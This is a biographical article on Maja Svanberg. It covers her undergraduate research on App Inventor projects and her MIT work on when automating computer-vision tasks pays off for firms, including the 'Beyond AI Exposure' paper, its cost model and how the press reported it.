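# Maja Svanberg: education, research career and work on the economics of AI automation

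## Education, first research and industry jobs before MIT

Maja Svanberg is a computer scientist who studies when it pays a firm to replace human work with AI. She is best known as the first author of "Beyond AI Exposure", a 2024 working paper on computer vision (AI that extracts information from images or video). Its main finding was that, at the costs of the time, US firms would have done better to leave most visual work to people, even where AI could do it. Her co-authors included Neil Thompson, who leads MIT FutureTech, a research group at MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL) that studies the economics of computing and AI. Svanberg's first research was on software that helps beginners learn to program, and she worked in industry before going to MIT.

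### Why exposure is not enough

Research on AI and jobs usually examines tasks, the separate activities that make up an occupation. A pharmacist, for example, checks prescriptions, counsels patients and orders stock, and a machine might do one of these well and another not at all. Researchers can use a list of tasks, such as the US Department of Labor's O*NET database of occupations, and assess whether AI could do each one. This gives a measure of AI exposure, which is whether AI could technically do or affect a task, regardless of cost.

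The problem is the phrase "regardless of cost". In an invented example, a firm has ten employees who each earn $50,000 a year and spend 5% of their time inspecting goods, so inspection costs the firm $25,000 a year. A vision system that costs $200,000 to build would take eight years to pay for itself, even if it ran for free, and the firm would probably not bother. A firm with a thousand such employees spends $2.5 million a year on the same task and would recover the $200,000 in about a month. The task is equally exposed in both firms. A high exposure score therefore means that change is possible, but it is little help in predicting when or where change will come first. It is even less help in predicting what will happen to whole jobs, since a pharmacist who no longer orders stock still has other work to do.

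Svanberg discussed her later research in an interview with the MIT Technology and Policy Program, the master's programme from which she graduated in 2023. She said she wanted to forecast the spread of computer vision "not solely based on whether there is a use-case for it", but also on whether it is a good investment. Other factors also slow adoption, but researchers can at least quantify cost.

### App Inventor at Wellesley

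Svanberg holds a Bachelor of Arts with Honors in Computer Science from Wellesley College, a women's liberal arts college near Boston, according to MIT FutureTech's biography, *Maja Svanberg*. There she worked with two of the college's computer scientists, Franklyn Turbak and Eni Mustafaraj, on research about MIT App Inventor, a tool that lets people who have never programmed build phone apps.

App Inventor users build apps by dragging and connecting blocks instead of typing code. Wellesley College's page *Franklyn (Lyn) Turbak* compares the blocks to jigsaw puzzle pieces. One block might stand for "when someone presses this button" and another for "play this sound". Blocks fit together only in valid combinations, so a beginner can't get stuck on a missing bracket but can still build an app that does the wrong thing. According to his own page, *Franklyn Turbak*, Turbak belongs to App Inventor's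 core development team and leads TinkerBlocks, a Wellesley group that tries to make block-based languages more expressive and easier to use.

MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science reported in a profile of the computer scientist Hal Abelson that App Inventor had hosted its 100 millionth project and registered its 20 millionth user. These projects give researchers who study how beginners learn an enormous record of what novices do outside set exercises. *Teaching Programming to Novices* (2020), a later large-scale analysis of App Inventor projects, examined which programming concepts typically appear in them. Turbak's group focuses more narrowly on what it calls missed abstraction opportunities. A typical case would be a beginner who builds the same stack of blocks five times when one reusable procedure would have been enough.

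A good share of any such collection, however, is not the users' own work, because beginners follow tutorials. One of App Inventor's starter tutorials has the learner put a picture of a cat on a button and make the phone meow. The thousands of people who finish it will have nearly identical projects, and a researcher who counts the blocks in them is measuring how the tutorial's author programs, not how the learners do. Tang's (2020) master's thesis at Leiden University, *Identification of Scratch projects’ Similarity Using Clustering Algorithms*, describes the same problem in Scratch, a blocks language for children. Scratch's public repository mixes self-made projects with ones that users built by following tutorials, books and online courses, which can distort research on the whole collection.

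### Separating original projects from copies

Svanberg's first listed paper, "Identifying Original Projects in App Inventor", addresses this problem. Mustafaraj, Turbak and Svanberg presented it in May 2017 at the conference of the Florida Artificial Intelligence Research Society, according to the TinkerBlocks publication list. They used hierarchical clustering on 902 projects by 16 students to distinguish the students' original projects from their copies of tutorials.

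Clustering means sorting things into groups by how alike they are, without defining the groups beforehand. To cluster apps, a program first turns each app into numbers, often as a feature vector, a list in which each number counts one kind of thing. If we count only button blocks, sound blocks and loops, a plain copy of the cat tutorial might be (1, 1, 0), a copy with a second sound (1, 2, 0), and a game made from scratch (6, 0, 4). The straight-line distance between the two cat apps is 1, while the game is about 6.5 from the first and 6.7 from the second.

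Hierarchical clustering usually starts with each project in its own group. The program repeatedly joins the two closest groups until all the projects form one tree. Here the cat apps join at a distance of 1, and the game joins them only beyond 6. The researcher picks a height at which to cut the tree. A cut at 3 keeps the cat apps together as suspected copies and leaves the game alone as a likely original.

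Tang used a different method, k-means, in which the researcher chooses the number of groups at the start. The program places that many centre points, assigns each project to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. The tree is appealing for finding tutorial copies because nobody knows in advance how many different tutorials the students followed.

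The tree's drawback is computing time. In its simplest form, the method compares every project with every other. For 902 projects that means 406,351 pairs, which is easily manageable, but Tang collected 508,704 Scratch projects, which would have meant about 129 billion pairs. Even with k-means the calculation took too long, so Tang reduced the collection to 10,000 projects. More than half of these fell into 534 clusters, the largest with 421 members. This gives some idea of how much near-duplication a public collection can hold, though a cluster is only a set of similar projects and may include more than tutorial copies.

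The more important limit of the Wellesley sample is that its 902 projects come from only 16 students, or about 56 projects each. Similarity can reveal a copy only if the collection also contains the tutorial or another copy of it, so a project based on a tutorial that only one student followed looks original. Two friends who build the same app together can also look as if they copied. Other projects can't be clearly classified, because the student starts from a tutorial and keeps adding until the app is arguably their own. None of this counts against the study as a first attempt, but the result may not carry over to millions of strangers who use different tutorials in different languages.

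On 8 July 2017, the same three researchers and Michael Dawson presented a follow-up paper in Pittsburgh. Its title, which begins "Work in Progress", refers to analyzing original projects as well as identifying them. It also describes App Inventor as an "open-ended" environment. This makes the task difficult because users build whatever they like, so there is no assignment to check their work against. The dblp bibliography lists Mustafaraj first, Svanberg second and Turbak last, whereas the TinkerBlocks list has Turbak first and Svanberg third. The discrepancy matters a little because author order often indicates who did the most work. Svanberg was the undergraduate in a group that included at least two professors.

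Her first solo publication is "Using Feature Vector Representations To Identify Similar Projects In App Inventor", from October 2017. The title refers to representing each project as a list of numbers. The choice of features determines how similar two projects appear. If the features are only block counts, for example, two apps with the same blocks in a different order are indistinguishable.

It was a small publication, a two-page summary of a poster Svanberg presented at a workshop in Raleigh, North Carolina. The workshop's call for papers, VL/HCC's *Blocks and Beyond 2* (2017), invited full papers of four to eight pages and position statements of up to four, and encouraged all attendees to bring a poster or demonstration. Twenty-two people showed posters or demonstrations, and the proceedings, from IEEE (2017), include summaries by eight of them, including Svanberg. Turbak and Mustafaraj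 had a full paper at the same workshop, written with Isabelle Li, also of Wellesley, on how App Inventor users employ procedures. To answer questions like that, the group needed to know whose work it was looking at.

### The honors thesis

In May 2018 Svanberg completed a senior honors thesis, "Suggested Blocks: Using Neural Networks to Aid Novice Programmers in App Inventor". A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes on examples until the outputs are useful. Svanberg aimed to help beginners by suggesting blocks, much as a phone suggests the next word of a message. Thomas Price and Tiffany Barnes had made a similar case at the Raleigh workshop, in a position paper arguing that blocks programming should offer learners intelligent support.

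The work on copies may have prepared Svanberg for the thesis, but this is a guess. A network trained on many tutorial projects will get very good at suggesting the next step of the tutorial, which doesn't help someone with an idea of their own.

Guessing the next block is harder than it may sound. Griebl, Fein and colleagues (2023), in *On the Applicability of Language Models to Block-Based Programs*, tested the idea on Scratch five years later. Their simpler method, the n-gram model, looks only at the last few blocks. With n = 3, the model estimates the chance that block c follows blocks a and b from how often it did so in the training projects:

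P(c | a, b) ≈ (number of times a, b, c occur in a row) / (number of times a, b occur in a row)

The model also assigns a little probability to sequences that were not in its training data. Griebl and colleagues compared a program that prints "Hello world!" ten times in Java, an ordinary text-based language, with the same program in Scratch. The Java version has 39 separate symbols and the Scratch version has five. Many of the 39 are symbols such as brackets and semicolons, which are easy to predict because the grammar requires them. Blocks languages are designed to spare beginners those symbols. The symbols that remain mostly represent real decisions, and they give a model less information to predict from. Griebl and colleagues also tried the transformer, a more powerful kind of neural network, and concluded that blocks make programs less predictable but that suggestions are still feasible.

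They also wrote that theirs was, to the best of their knowledge, the first implementation of code completion for a blocks language. Svanberg's 2018 undergraduate thesis, "Suggested Blocks", seems to conflict somewhat with that claim, though the two may differ in what they suggest and how, and undergraduate theses are not widely read. Svanberg was still early to work on the problem. Help for App Inventor users has since gone beyond single blocks. For an MIT thesis, *AI-Augmented Interface for Incremental App Development in MIT App Inventor*, Granquist (2024) built a tool that lets students describe a change in ordinary language and then makes it in their app.

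### Spotify, Palantir and Einride

Svanberg told the MIT Technology and Policy Program that she had loved research as an undergraduate but took an engineering job when she graduated from Wellesley. According to MIT FutureTech, she has worked as a product manager and data engineer at Spotify, the Swedish music streaming company. She has also worked as a forward deployed engineer at Palantir Technologies, an American data analysis software company, where engineers with that title work directly with customers to fit the software to their needs, and as a data scientist at Einride, a Swedish freight company that runs electric and self-driving trucks.

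FutureTech doesn't date these posts or say that all of them came before MIT. Svanberg said in 2023 that she had spent two years on the master's programme, so she must have started it in about 2021. Her honors thesis is from May 2018, which leaves roughly three years in between and agrees with her own "a few years (and a pandemic)". The Technology and Policy Program describes her as a data engineer and technical leader before MIT. FutureTech gives data engineer as her title at Spotify, so that job very probably belongs to this period. The Palantir and Einride jobs could too, but either might have been a summer job during the degree. FutureTech's biography describes her as a current student, so none of the three jobs is likely to be later than 2023.

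The biography also lists education technology, differential privacy and causal inference as fields of her earlier research. Education technology clearly refers to her App Inventor work. Differential privacy is a mathematical way of publishing statistics about a group while revealing almost nothing about any one member, and causal inference uses data to work out whether one thing causes another. Her Wellesley papers are not about these two fields, and it is unclear where or when she worked on either. Marika Swanberg, who has published on differential privacy, is a different person.

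## Master's research at MIT and the 2023 thesis

Svanberg told the MIT Technology and Policy Program (TPP) in 2023 that, by the time she applied to MIT, her interests were shifting from "nitty-gritty technical problems" to the social consequences of her work. She also missed research. She would have gone straight into a PhD, but most programmes in Europe required a master's degree first. Of the programmes she considered, only TPP would let her spend substantial time on research, so she called the choice "a no-brainer".

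Her work with MIT FutureTech centred on AI and the labor market. Neil Thompson advised her thesis, "The Economic Advantage of Computer Vision Over Human Labor, and Its Market Implications", which MIT issued in June 2023. It won TPP's thesis prize that year.

Svanberg wrote the thesis alone as part of a larger project, which she planned to finish over the following summer. That project evidently led to "Beyond AI Exposure", whose five authors describe the thesis as an early draft. The thesis already had the central question and main finding. It also included an argument about market power and workers that the team did not pursue in the joint paper. The joint paper gives the equations and dollar figures in full, though the team may have revised some of them after June 2023.

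### When a machine costs less than a person

Svanberg (2023), in *The Economic Advantage of Computer Vision Over Human Labor*, starts from the premise that deploying a technology is ultimately an economic decision. Her framework compares the cost of an AI system with the pay of the people who do the task now. She applied it to computer vision in the US non-farm economy, using earlier research on what vision systems cost and government data on wages, tasks and firm sizes. In its simplest form, the rule is that a firm should automate when

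workers × pay × share of time on the task > yearly cost of the system

The left side is what the firm spends each year on having people do the task. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, took wages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, firm sizes from the Census Bureau and tasks from O*NET. "Share of time" is approximate because nobody has measured how long workers spend on tasks such as a baker's inspection of flour, so they weighted tasks by O*NET's ratings of their importance to an occupation.

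In one example, a small bakery considers using a camera and a trained model to spot spoiled ingredients. Its five bakers each earn $48,000 a year, and checking food quality is about 6% of their duties. The bakery could therefore save at most 5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year.

Svanberg and colleagues divided the cost of a system into engineering, data, computing for training, and computing for daily use. For engineering, they assumed $1,765,000 up front and $242,840 a year for maintenance. Both figures are rough because they come from one case study of a forecasting system, not a vision system, and were applied to every task. They also estimated the cost of a bare-bones system, assuming that data and computing were free and the only expense was a small engineering team.

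They assume that a system lasts five years and discount future money at 5% a year. At that rate, five yearly payments of $1, starting now, are worth about $4.55 today, so dividing the up-front cost of $1,765,000 by 4.55 gives a yearly cost of about $388,000. Each baker accounts for $2,880 of inspection work a year, so dividing the yearly cost by $2,880 gives the number of bakers a firm would need to break even.

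| | Full system, before data and computing | Bare-bones system |
|---|---|---|
| Up-front engineering | $1,765,000 | $165,000 |
| Yearly maintenance | $242,840 | $122,840 |
| Total as a yearly cost | about $631,000 | about $159,000 |
| Bakers needed to break even | 220 | 56 |

The team calls the break-even point "minimum viable scale", the deployment size at which an AI system's average cost falls to that of human labor. It exists because labor costs rise in proportion to the number of bakers, while a vision system costs nearly the same to build for one bakery as for a hundred. Running the system is almost free, since the computing that replaces one baker's inspections costs at most $48 a year by the joint paper's formula.

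Svanberg and colleagues credit the term to Borge, an earlier master's student of Thompson's. In *Deep pockets* (2022), he showed that more accurate systems need larger deployments to pay off. He also argued that this would concentrate market demand and give rise to new platforms, so part of Svanberg's market argument was already known in the group a year before her thesis.

One weakness of the rule is that it treats automation as all or nothing. A cheap system that handles the easy cases and leaves the rest to a person might pay for itself well below the break-even point. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), including four of Svanberg's former co-authors, have since modelled automation as a matter of degree in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*.

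### Why only the largest firms come out ahead

Svanberg found that computer vision could replace human labor across industries, but would have an economic advantage only in the very largest companies. In smaller companies, the wages paid for the task don't cover the cost of developing the system.

A firm with 5,000 employees is larger than 99.9% of American firms, yet Svanberg and colleagues estimate that it could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. Profitability depends on how many people do a particular task, not how many work at the firm. If 200 of the 5,000 were bakers, the firm would still have fewer than the 220 it needs to make the full system profitable. The other 4,800 employees don't count towards that number, because a model that recognises mouldy flour can't check delivery vans for dents. But large firms employ so many people that the team could later arrive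 at an overall figure of 23% of the pay for vision tasks as profitable to automate.

In her TPP interview, Svanberg said that computer vision is less expensive than human labor "across the economy", but that this is true only within the very largest firms. She seems to mean that computer vision costs less than human labor if one system can serve every baker in the country, but usually costs more if each firm has to build its own.

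### Why data is the main cost

Engineering costs alone would keep most small firms from developing a vision system, but Svanberg identifies data as the main driver of the total cost. This is a little surprising, since photographs are cheap. The explanation is a scaling law, a measured relationship between an AI model's performance and the data, computing power and model size used.

The joint paper relies on one from Thompson, Fleming and colleagues (2024), in *A Model for Estimating the Economic Costs of Computer Vision Systems*. They fitted it to 48 results from earlier research and eight deployments at clients of IBM. The thesis came out before that paper, but Thompson's team had a prototype of the model in late 2022, so Svanberg probably used an earlier version. A firm usually starts with a model that someone else has trained on general images and fine-tunes it, which means training it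 further on examples of the firm's own task. In that case the error rate falls roughly as

error ∝ (number of examples)^−0.123

The exponent is so small that ten times as much data multiplies the error by 10^−0.123, or about 0.75, which turns a 4% error rate into 3%. Halving the error takes about 280 times as much data. The exponent is uncertain, but even at 0.15 a firm would need about 100 times as much data to halve the error.

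In an example from Thompson and colleagues, a system that is right 96.5% of the time needs about 149,000 examples. At 63 cents each, the data costs about $93,000, while the computing to train the system costs less than $10,000. Their cost model leaves out staff, and the data costs little compared with $1,765,000 of up-front engineering. But by the same equation, raising accuracy from 96.5% to about 97.6% takes 19 times as much data, which costs as much as the engineering. The firm also has to keep buying data, because the system gets worse as products and surroundings change. Svanberg and colleagues assume that the firm retrains it once a year.

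Data is the main cost for tasks that allow few mistakes, though not necessarily for others, and the estimates are least reliable for those same tasks. The cost model's input data included no accuracies above 95%, and around 40% of vision tasks need more than that. Thompson and colleagues tested their equation on six deployments they had held back. It was roughly right for five, but for the sixth it predicted an error rate of 1% when the actual rate was 45%.

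### From restricted data to market power

Svanberg then argues that automation is not the only way in which AI could harm workers. The argument has four steps:

1. Firms with existing operations have data that newcomers can't get, which favors incumbents.
2. This advantage, together with the efficiency that AI brings, makes markets more concentrated.
3. Concentration might cause "a systemic power shift from workers to firms".
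4. Policymakers should therefore make it easier for companies in an industry to share data, which would lower the barriers to entry.

A company that bakes ten thousand loaves a day can photograph them all, but a new company has none to photograph. Svanberg and colleagues describe a real manufacturer of industrial parts that wanted a system to recognise its own proprietary parts from customers' pictures of broken ones. An outside AI company is unlikely to have enough of those pictures. Radsch (2026) likewise argues in *Layered Data Layered Power* that control of data raises barriers to entry, using Google's search monopoly as the main case.

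Manne and Auer (2024), in *From Data Myths to Data Reality*, take the opposite view. They argue that if large stores of data entrenched incumbents, Alphabet, Meta, Apple and Amazon should have had a meaningful advantage in generative AI, yet these companies had failed to outcompete startups such as OpenAI and Midjourney. This is a good argument against the claim that the company with the most data always wins. It is less effective against Svanberg, because a startup can train a chatbot largely on text from the open web but can't get data on a factory's broken parts there.

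The scaling law is the bigger problem for her argument. An incumbent with ten times as much data as a newcomer has an error rate only about a quarter lower, and customers may not notice the difference. The advantage is modest unless the task has a strict minimum accuracy and the newcomer can't afford the data to reach it, in which case it is decisive.

On the second step, Ciuriak (2026) argues that the data-driven economy tends towards a "winner takes most" environment dominated by superstar firms. There is also some evidence for the efficiency part. ITIF's *Adoption of Advanced Technologies Associated With Higher Labor Productivity in 2016–2018* (2022) summarises a study of 300,000 American businesses by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors. Firms that had adopted at least one of five technologies, including AI, had 11.4% higher labor productivity than firms that had adopted none. But the five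 also include cloud computing and specialized software, and productive firms may be more likely to buy new technology.

The best counterargument comes from Svanberg's own later work. Svanberg and colleagues note that vision tasks are a small part of a firm's costs, so being better at them is unlikely to win much of the market in most areas. They estimate that vision tasks account for 1.6% of labor compensation in US non-farm businesses. An average firm that automated all of its vision work at no cost would therefore save 1.6% of its labor costs, which is rarely enough to drive out a competitor. The second step is more plausible for AI in general, which Svanberg also had in mind, or for the few industries where workers spend most of the day on visual tasks.

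Concentration could also arise among the companies that sell AI rather than those that use it. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, her adviser, Thompson, expects a natural monopoly, a market that can support only one provider or a few, if only big models have advanced capabilities. If small models have them too, he expects the technology to spread widely. MIT Sloan has reported on researchers who think that much of humanity may well gain access to powerful models as computers get cheaper. That would help newcomers, although they would still need to obtain pictures of the broken parts.

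The third step is probably the weakest. Svanberg's argument requires concentration among employers, because workers' bargaining power is usually thought to depend on having other places to work. If three bakeries in a town become one, a baker who wants a raise can no longer threaten to move next door. Concentration among sellers does not necessarily have this effect, since a firm can dominate the national market for its product and still compete for staff with every other employer in the area.

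In a doctoral thesis on Swedish industry, German Bender found that workers can gain from automation if they can influence the process, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Workers benefit from automation and AI*. This may not carry over to the United States because Sweden has unusually strong unions, but it suggests that the power shift Svanberg wrote "might" happen depends on labor institutions as well as market structure.

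Mayer-Schönberger (2025) has since proposed a remedy similar to Svanberg's. *Why Data Should Be Shared* argues that breaking up large platforms treats the symptoms of data concentration and not the cause. He wants the law to require large firms to give competitors access to selected, anonymised data, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Unlocking innovation through data access*. Svanberg's proposal is milder, since she wrote of facilitating data-sharing, which could mean no more than helping companies that want to cooperate, as some have done in NVIDIA's project on self-driving cars.

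Sharing data may not be enough. A contributor to the Ada Lovelace Institute argues that the monopolisation of AI is not primarily a data issue, and points to the nearly £400 million that the AI company DeepMind spent on staff and related costs in 2018. The bakery example supports the same conclusion on a smaller scale, because a firm would need 56 bakers to justify even a bare-bones system with free data. Another difficulty, according to Radsch, is that market power increasingly comes from controlling how future data is generated and who gets it. A firm that receives a competitor's old pictures would still have no new ones for retraining its system the next year.

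*The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets* is a theoretical analysis in which firms benefit from sharing data, but consumers can end up worse off because the firms compete less on price and invest less in innovation.

A data-sharing policy meant to protect workers could instead expose them to automation, because high fixed costs keep the five bakers' inspection work safe. If bakeries pooled their data, one provider could build a single system and sell it to all of them, known as AI-as-a-service, and the deployment would easily pass minimum viable scale. Svanberg and colleagues write that this route would probably need industry collaborations or policies that enable data-sharing, and that it would make many more tasks worth automating. Some of her co-authors later warned, in Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, that such platforms could become natural monopolies.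 Data-sharing might then help small bakeries keep up with large ones while their bakers lose the inspection work and the platform's owner keeps much of the savings.

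## The 2024 paper "Beyond AI Exposure" and its reception

Svanberg, the first author, and colleagues released "Beyond AI Exposure" in January 2024, about seven months after the thesis. Among the coauthors, Wensu Li was a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, and Brian Goehring led AI research at IBM's Institute for Business Value. Martin Fleming, a former chief economist of IBM, had moved to The Productivity Institute, a British research organisation. Neil Thompson is the last and corresponding author.

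"Beyond AI Exposure" does not list what each of its five authors contributed. Economists often list authors alphabetically, but these five did not, so the order probably reflects how much each contributed, with the senior researcher last. The cost comparison was already in Svanberg's thesis, but the comparison with ordinary job turnover seems to have been added later, since the team did not look up the turnover figures until December 2023.

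The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab paid for the project. TIME reported that the team had submitted the paper to the journal *Management Science*, but no journal seems to have published it.

### From job descriptions to costs

The team started with O*NET, which then listed 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. Many tasks mix several skills, so the researchers split them by the "work activities" that O*NET attaches to each. For example, one O*NET task is to operate diagnostic equipment and interpret the images, but only the interpreting counts as a vision task. They picked 190 activities that a vision system might do, which left 1,922 combinations of task and activity. They reviewed these by hand and kept 420, of which 414 exist in US non-farm businesses.

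Deciding which tasks to include took a lot of judgement. The team left out a costume attendant's check of how costumes look on stage, because each production needs new standards. It left out reading gauges, because a digital gauge is cheaper than a camera pointed at an old one. It also left out driving and flying, because they need complex machinery as well as computer vision. The estimates therefore don't cover self-driving vehicles, probably the best-known use of computer vision.

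Next, the researchers needed to know how accurate a system would have to be. Through Prolific, a website that recruits people for surveys, they asked people familiar with each task for the highest error rate a worker could have and "still be considered qualified to do it". They got nine answers per task on average and used the mean. For 33 tasks they found nobody suitable, so they used the average for the other tasks, which was 92% accuracy.

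The question uses a worker who only just keeps the job as its standard. This favors the machine, since an employer may want more from an expensive system than from its worst acceptable employee. Respondents must also give a number that few people have ever thought about. Their precision matters a great deal because halving the error, from 8% to 4% for example, takes hundreds of times as much data.

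The survey also asked whether pictures of the work and records of the outcome already exist and, if not, how expensive they would be to collect. The team converted the answers into prices using its own scale. "Very cheap", such as a camera over a conveyor belt, became half a cent, and "very expensive", such as new specialty equipment, became about $15.63. A training example needs both a picture and an outcome, so it costs at most $31.25.

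The scaling law then gives the number of examples needed to reach the required accuracy. A system that must distinguish many categories needs more examples. Survey respondents couldn't reliably judge the number of categories, so the researchers estimated it themselves.

"Beyond AI Exposure" adds a $1,765,000 engineering bill to the cost of data and computing. About four fifths of it pays for six IBM engineers at $40,000 a month each for six months. The client's own engineers cost $16,666 a month each in the same case study. A firm that could staff the whole project at that rate would pay a little over half as much for engineering.

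Finally, the team compared these costs with wages and benefits at firms of each size. Public data don't show how many bakers or nurses a particular firm employs, so the researchers assumed that a firm's occupations are all equally large and that

number of occupations = 10 × (number of sites)^(1/4)

A firm with 16 sites then has 20 occupations, and if it employs 1,000 people, 50 of them do each job. Real firms spread workers less evenly across jobs. A supermarket chain has thousands of cashiers and one chief executive, so the formula probably understates how many people share the most common jobs, which are also the ones most worth automating.

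### What each percentage is a share of

The paper's results are easy to mix up because some are shares of jobs and others are shares of pay.

| Result | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
| 36% | US non-farm jobs: those with at least one vision task |
| 8% | US non-farm jobs: those with at least one vision task worth automating |
| 1.6% | US non-farm pay: the part that goes to vision tasks |
| 0.4% | US non-farm pay: the part that goes to vision tasks worth automating |
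| 23% | Pay for vision tasks: the part worth automating if each firm builds its own systems |
| 49% | Pay for vision tasks: the same, with bare-bones systems |
| 88% | Pay for vision tasks: the part worth automating if one system does each task for the whole economy |

Adding to the confusion, 23% is also roughly the share of exposed jobs that have a task worth automating (8% out of 36%).

The 88% figure is an upper limit because it compares the cost of one shared system with everything that US non-farm businesses pay people for the task, which assumes that every firm would use the system. In their article for Brookings, Fleming and Thompson add the condition that providers keep prices at competitive levels. A monopolist could charge only slightly less than the wages its system replaces, which would give customers little reason to switch. But a provider may not need the whole country, since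 most of the gain already appears when one system serves an industry group, the narrowest grouping the team tested.

The 23% estimate is more robust than its rough inputs might suggest. When Svanberg and colleagues varied one cost assumption at a time, including an 80% cut in engineering costs, the share never rose above 33%. If a system were worth twice as much to the firm as the worker it replaced, the share would be 30%. The potential savings differ so much between tasks that halving or doubling a cost changes whether automation is worthwhile for only a few of them. For some tasks, the savings would not cover even a $1,000 system, while for others they would justify spending more than $100 million.

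The team also tested its measures against unemployment data from 2010 to 2020. Together, its scores for exposure and economic attractiveness explain 10.9% of the variation in unemployment risk between groups of occupations. Most earlier measures explain less than 3%, but the best explains 10.7%. This is weak support for the model, because the margin over the best earlier measure is only 0.2 percentage points and computer vision can't have caused much of the unemployment in that decade.

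### Falling costs and ordinary job turnover

The researchers modelled the total cost of a system falling by 10%, 20% or 50% a year from 2022. With a 50% annual fall, half of vision-task pay would be worth automating by 2026. Costs would by then have halved four times, so in this model raising the share from 23% to 50% takes roughly a sixteenfold fall in cost. That would take about 12 years at 20% a year and about 26 years at 10%, which fits the team's finding that at 10% the share would still be under half in 2042.

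It is hard to say which rate of cost decline is realistic. The team cites an estimate that computing gets 22% cheaper each year, but computing is a small part of the total cost. The costs of data and engineers show no such steady trend, and the costs that fall slowest eventually determine how fast the total falls.

Shared platforms could also make more automation worthwhile. If the number of workers that one system can serve grew by 20% a year, much of the work would become worth automating within a decade, but at 5% it would take decades. The team doubts that platforms will spread quickly, because a system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound images, and each customer takes effort to win. The team cites a sales blogger's estimate that as few as 20% of business software deals succeed.

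They then compared the losses with ordinary job turnover. Between 2017 and 2019, US private employers eliminated about 11% of jobs a year and created slightly more. In the 50% scenario, if firms automate every task in the year it becomes worthwhile, annual losses peak at 6% to 8% of vision-task pay. *Which Tasks Are Cost-Effective to Automate with Computer Vision?*, a 2024 brief by the same five people for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, puts turnover at 22.5% a year and the peak loss at 5% to 7%. Its turnover figure comes from another agency and covers more years. The brief doesn't explain the lower peak, but losses stay below turnover in both versions.

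This comparison leaves out the initial period. If 23% of vision-task pay is already worth automating, firms have a lot of work they could automate now, and Svanberg and colleagues expect "a significant shock to the labor market" before the pace settles. Even that first wave is small for the whole economy. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of all pay, so 23% of them is about 0.4%. The later peak of 8% of vision-task pay is about 0.13% of all pay. On these figures, computer vision alone could hardly cause mass unemployment, whatever the timing. The paper doesn't estimate what would happen if several kinds of AI advanced at once, which is a harder question.

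It is also unclear whether these losses would come on top of existing turnover. The team expects some overlap, since firms would probably use AI partly where they are already automating by other means.

### Who spoke for the paper

Thompson did nearly all the public speaking about the paper. MIT CSAIL's announcement, *Rethinking AI's impact*, quotes Thompson and Fleming and mentions Svanberg near the end as an affiliate researcher. CNN, Bloomberg and TIME all quoted Thompson, whom TIME called the lead author. According to MIT News, Thompson also told *New Scientist* that there are many tasks to which AI could apply, "but actually cost-wise you just wouldn't want to do it". In April 2024 Thompson presented the paper at a webinar of the Luohan Academy, a research institute founded by Alibaba. Heads of research groups commonly speak for their group's work, but as a result Svanberg's own views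 on the finished paper are hard to find. Her interview with the Technology and Policy Program dates from 2023, when the project was still under way.

Several reports misstated the paper's findings, though TIME reported its percentages correctly. In *AI far too expensive to replace humans in most jobs*, Rai (2024) wrote for Bloomberg that AI could effectively supplant "only 23% of workers, measured in terms of dollar wages", but the paper's figure for all workers' pay is 0.4%. Rai also reported that 3% of tasks were cost-effective to automate and that this could rise to 40% by 2030, but neither number is in the paper. In *We may not lose our jobs to robots so quickly*, Thorbecke, writing for CNN, applied the 23% to jobs that "AI tools" could do, although the team studied only computer vision. MIT's own coverage was also inaccurate. In *Automation may be possible*, Stackpole wrote for MIT Sloan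 that cost and technical barriers could leave about three-quarters of jobs unchanged in the near term.

Most of these mistakes make the paper sound broader than it is. Someone who read only the headlines could think that MIT had found AI in general too expensive, but the team estimated costs only for computer vision, which could do tasks that account for 1.6% of pay.

The announcement from MIT CSAIL included one outside opinion, from Antonin Bergeaud, an economist at HEC Paris. Bergeaud said that estimates based on exposure often assume that firms will automate a job if they can, and praised the team for working out the costs from installation to maintenance. Bergeaud was struck that a system only as good as a human would often be "prohibitively expensive to adopt". Comments in a university's own announcement are likely to be friendly, but later research supports the general idea. In *Beyond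 Exposure* (2026), Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues built an index from workers' productivity relative to pay, AI's productivity and the cost of using AI. The index accounts for almost 60% of the differences in AI adoption between occupations, against 14% for exposure alone. They inferred the costs partly from adoption itself, which probably makes the index seem to fit better than it does, but the gap is large.

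In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a newer MIT estimate that AI could already replace nearly 12% of the US workforce. It cited the cost finding in "Beyond AI Exposure" as a reason not to read that estimate as a forecast of job losses.

### Cheaper general models

The main objection is that the estimates describe one kind of AI at early-2020s costs. The wages are from 2022 and the cloud price is from April 2023. To work out computing costs, the team assumed a model the size of VGG-19, a vision network from 2014. General models that accept pictures as well as text have since become common. A baker can photograph flour and ask such a model whether it looks spoiled, without collecting any training examples. If the answer is good enough, the cost of data, which Svanberg identified in her thesis as the main driver of the total, largely disappears.

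TIME raised a version of this objection in January 2024. A firm would need many labelled pictures to teach a vision system to tell medicine bottles apart with 99.9% accuracy, but it can sometimes customize a language model by writing down the rules. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 could moderate online content using a detailed policy document and a few labelled examples.

Thompson's group has since accepted part of the point. Li and colleagues wrote in 2026 that firms increasingly start with off-the-shelf systems, which are good enough for some tasks. For many others, they argue, firms still have to pay for their own data, computing or a larger model. According to ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026), another recent MIT study projects that by 2029 AI could succeed at most of the tasks studied 80% to 95% of the time, at a minimally sufficient quality. In the 2024 survey, the accuracy required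 averaged 92%, and around 40% of tasks needed more than 95%. Success rates and accuracy are different measures, but as a rough guide the projection suggests that general models will be good enough for many visual tasks, though not the strictest.

Svanberg and colleagues had anticipated the objection, noting that their cost model already assumes a firm starts from a general model and pays only to specialize it. They doubted that general models would make this step unnecessary, because much of the data is private and they expected the rising cost of training to slow progress. The point about private data still holds for things like a manufacturer's own parts. The expected slowdown looks doubtful now that MIT researchers project such broad improvement by 2029.

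Thompson gave TIME a stronger reply, saying that language models may well be easier to customize, but "so long as a small engineering team is needed" to fit the system into a company's workflow, the cost remains restrictive. In the bare-bones scenario, where that team is the only expense, firms would still find only 49% of vision-task pay worth automating. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a free model means full automation, but it is also a large concession, since 49% is more than double the headline figure.
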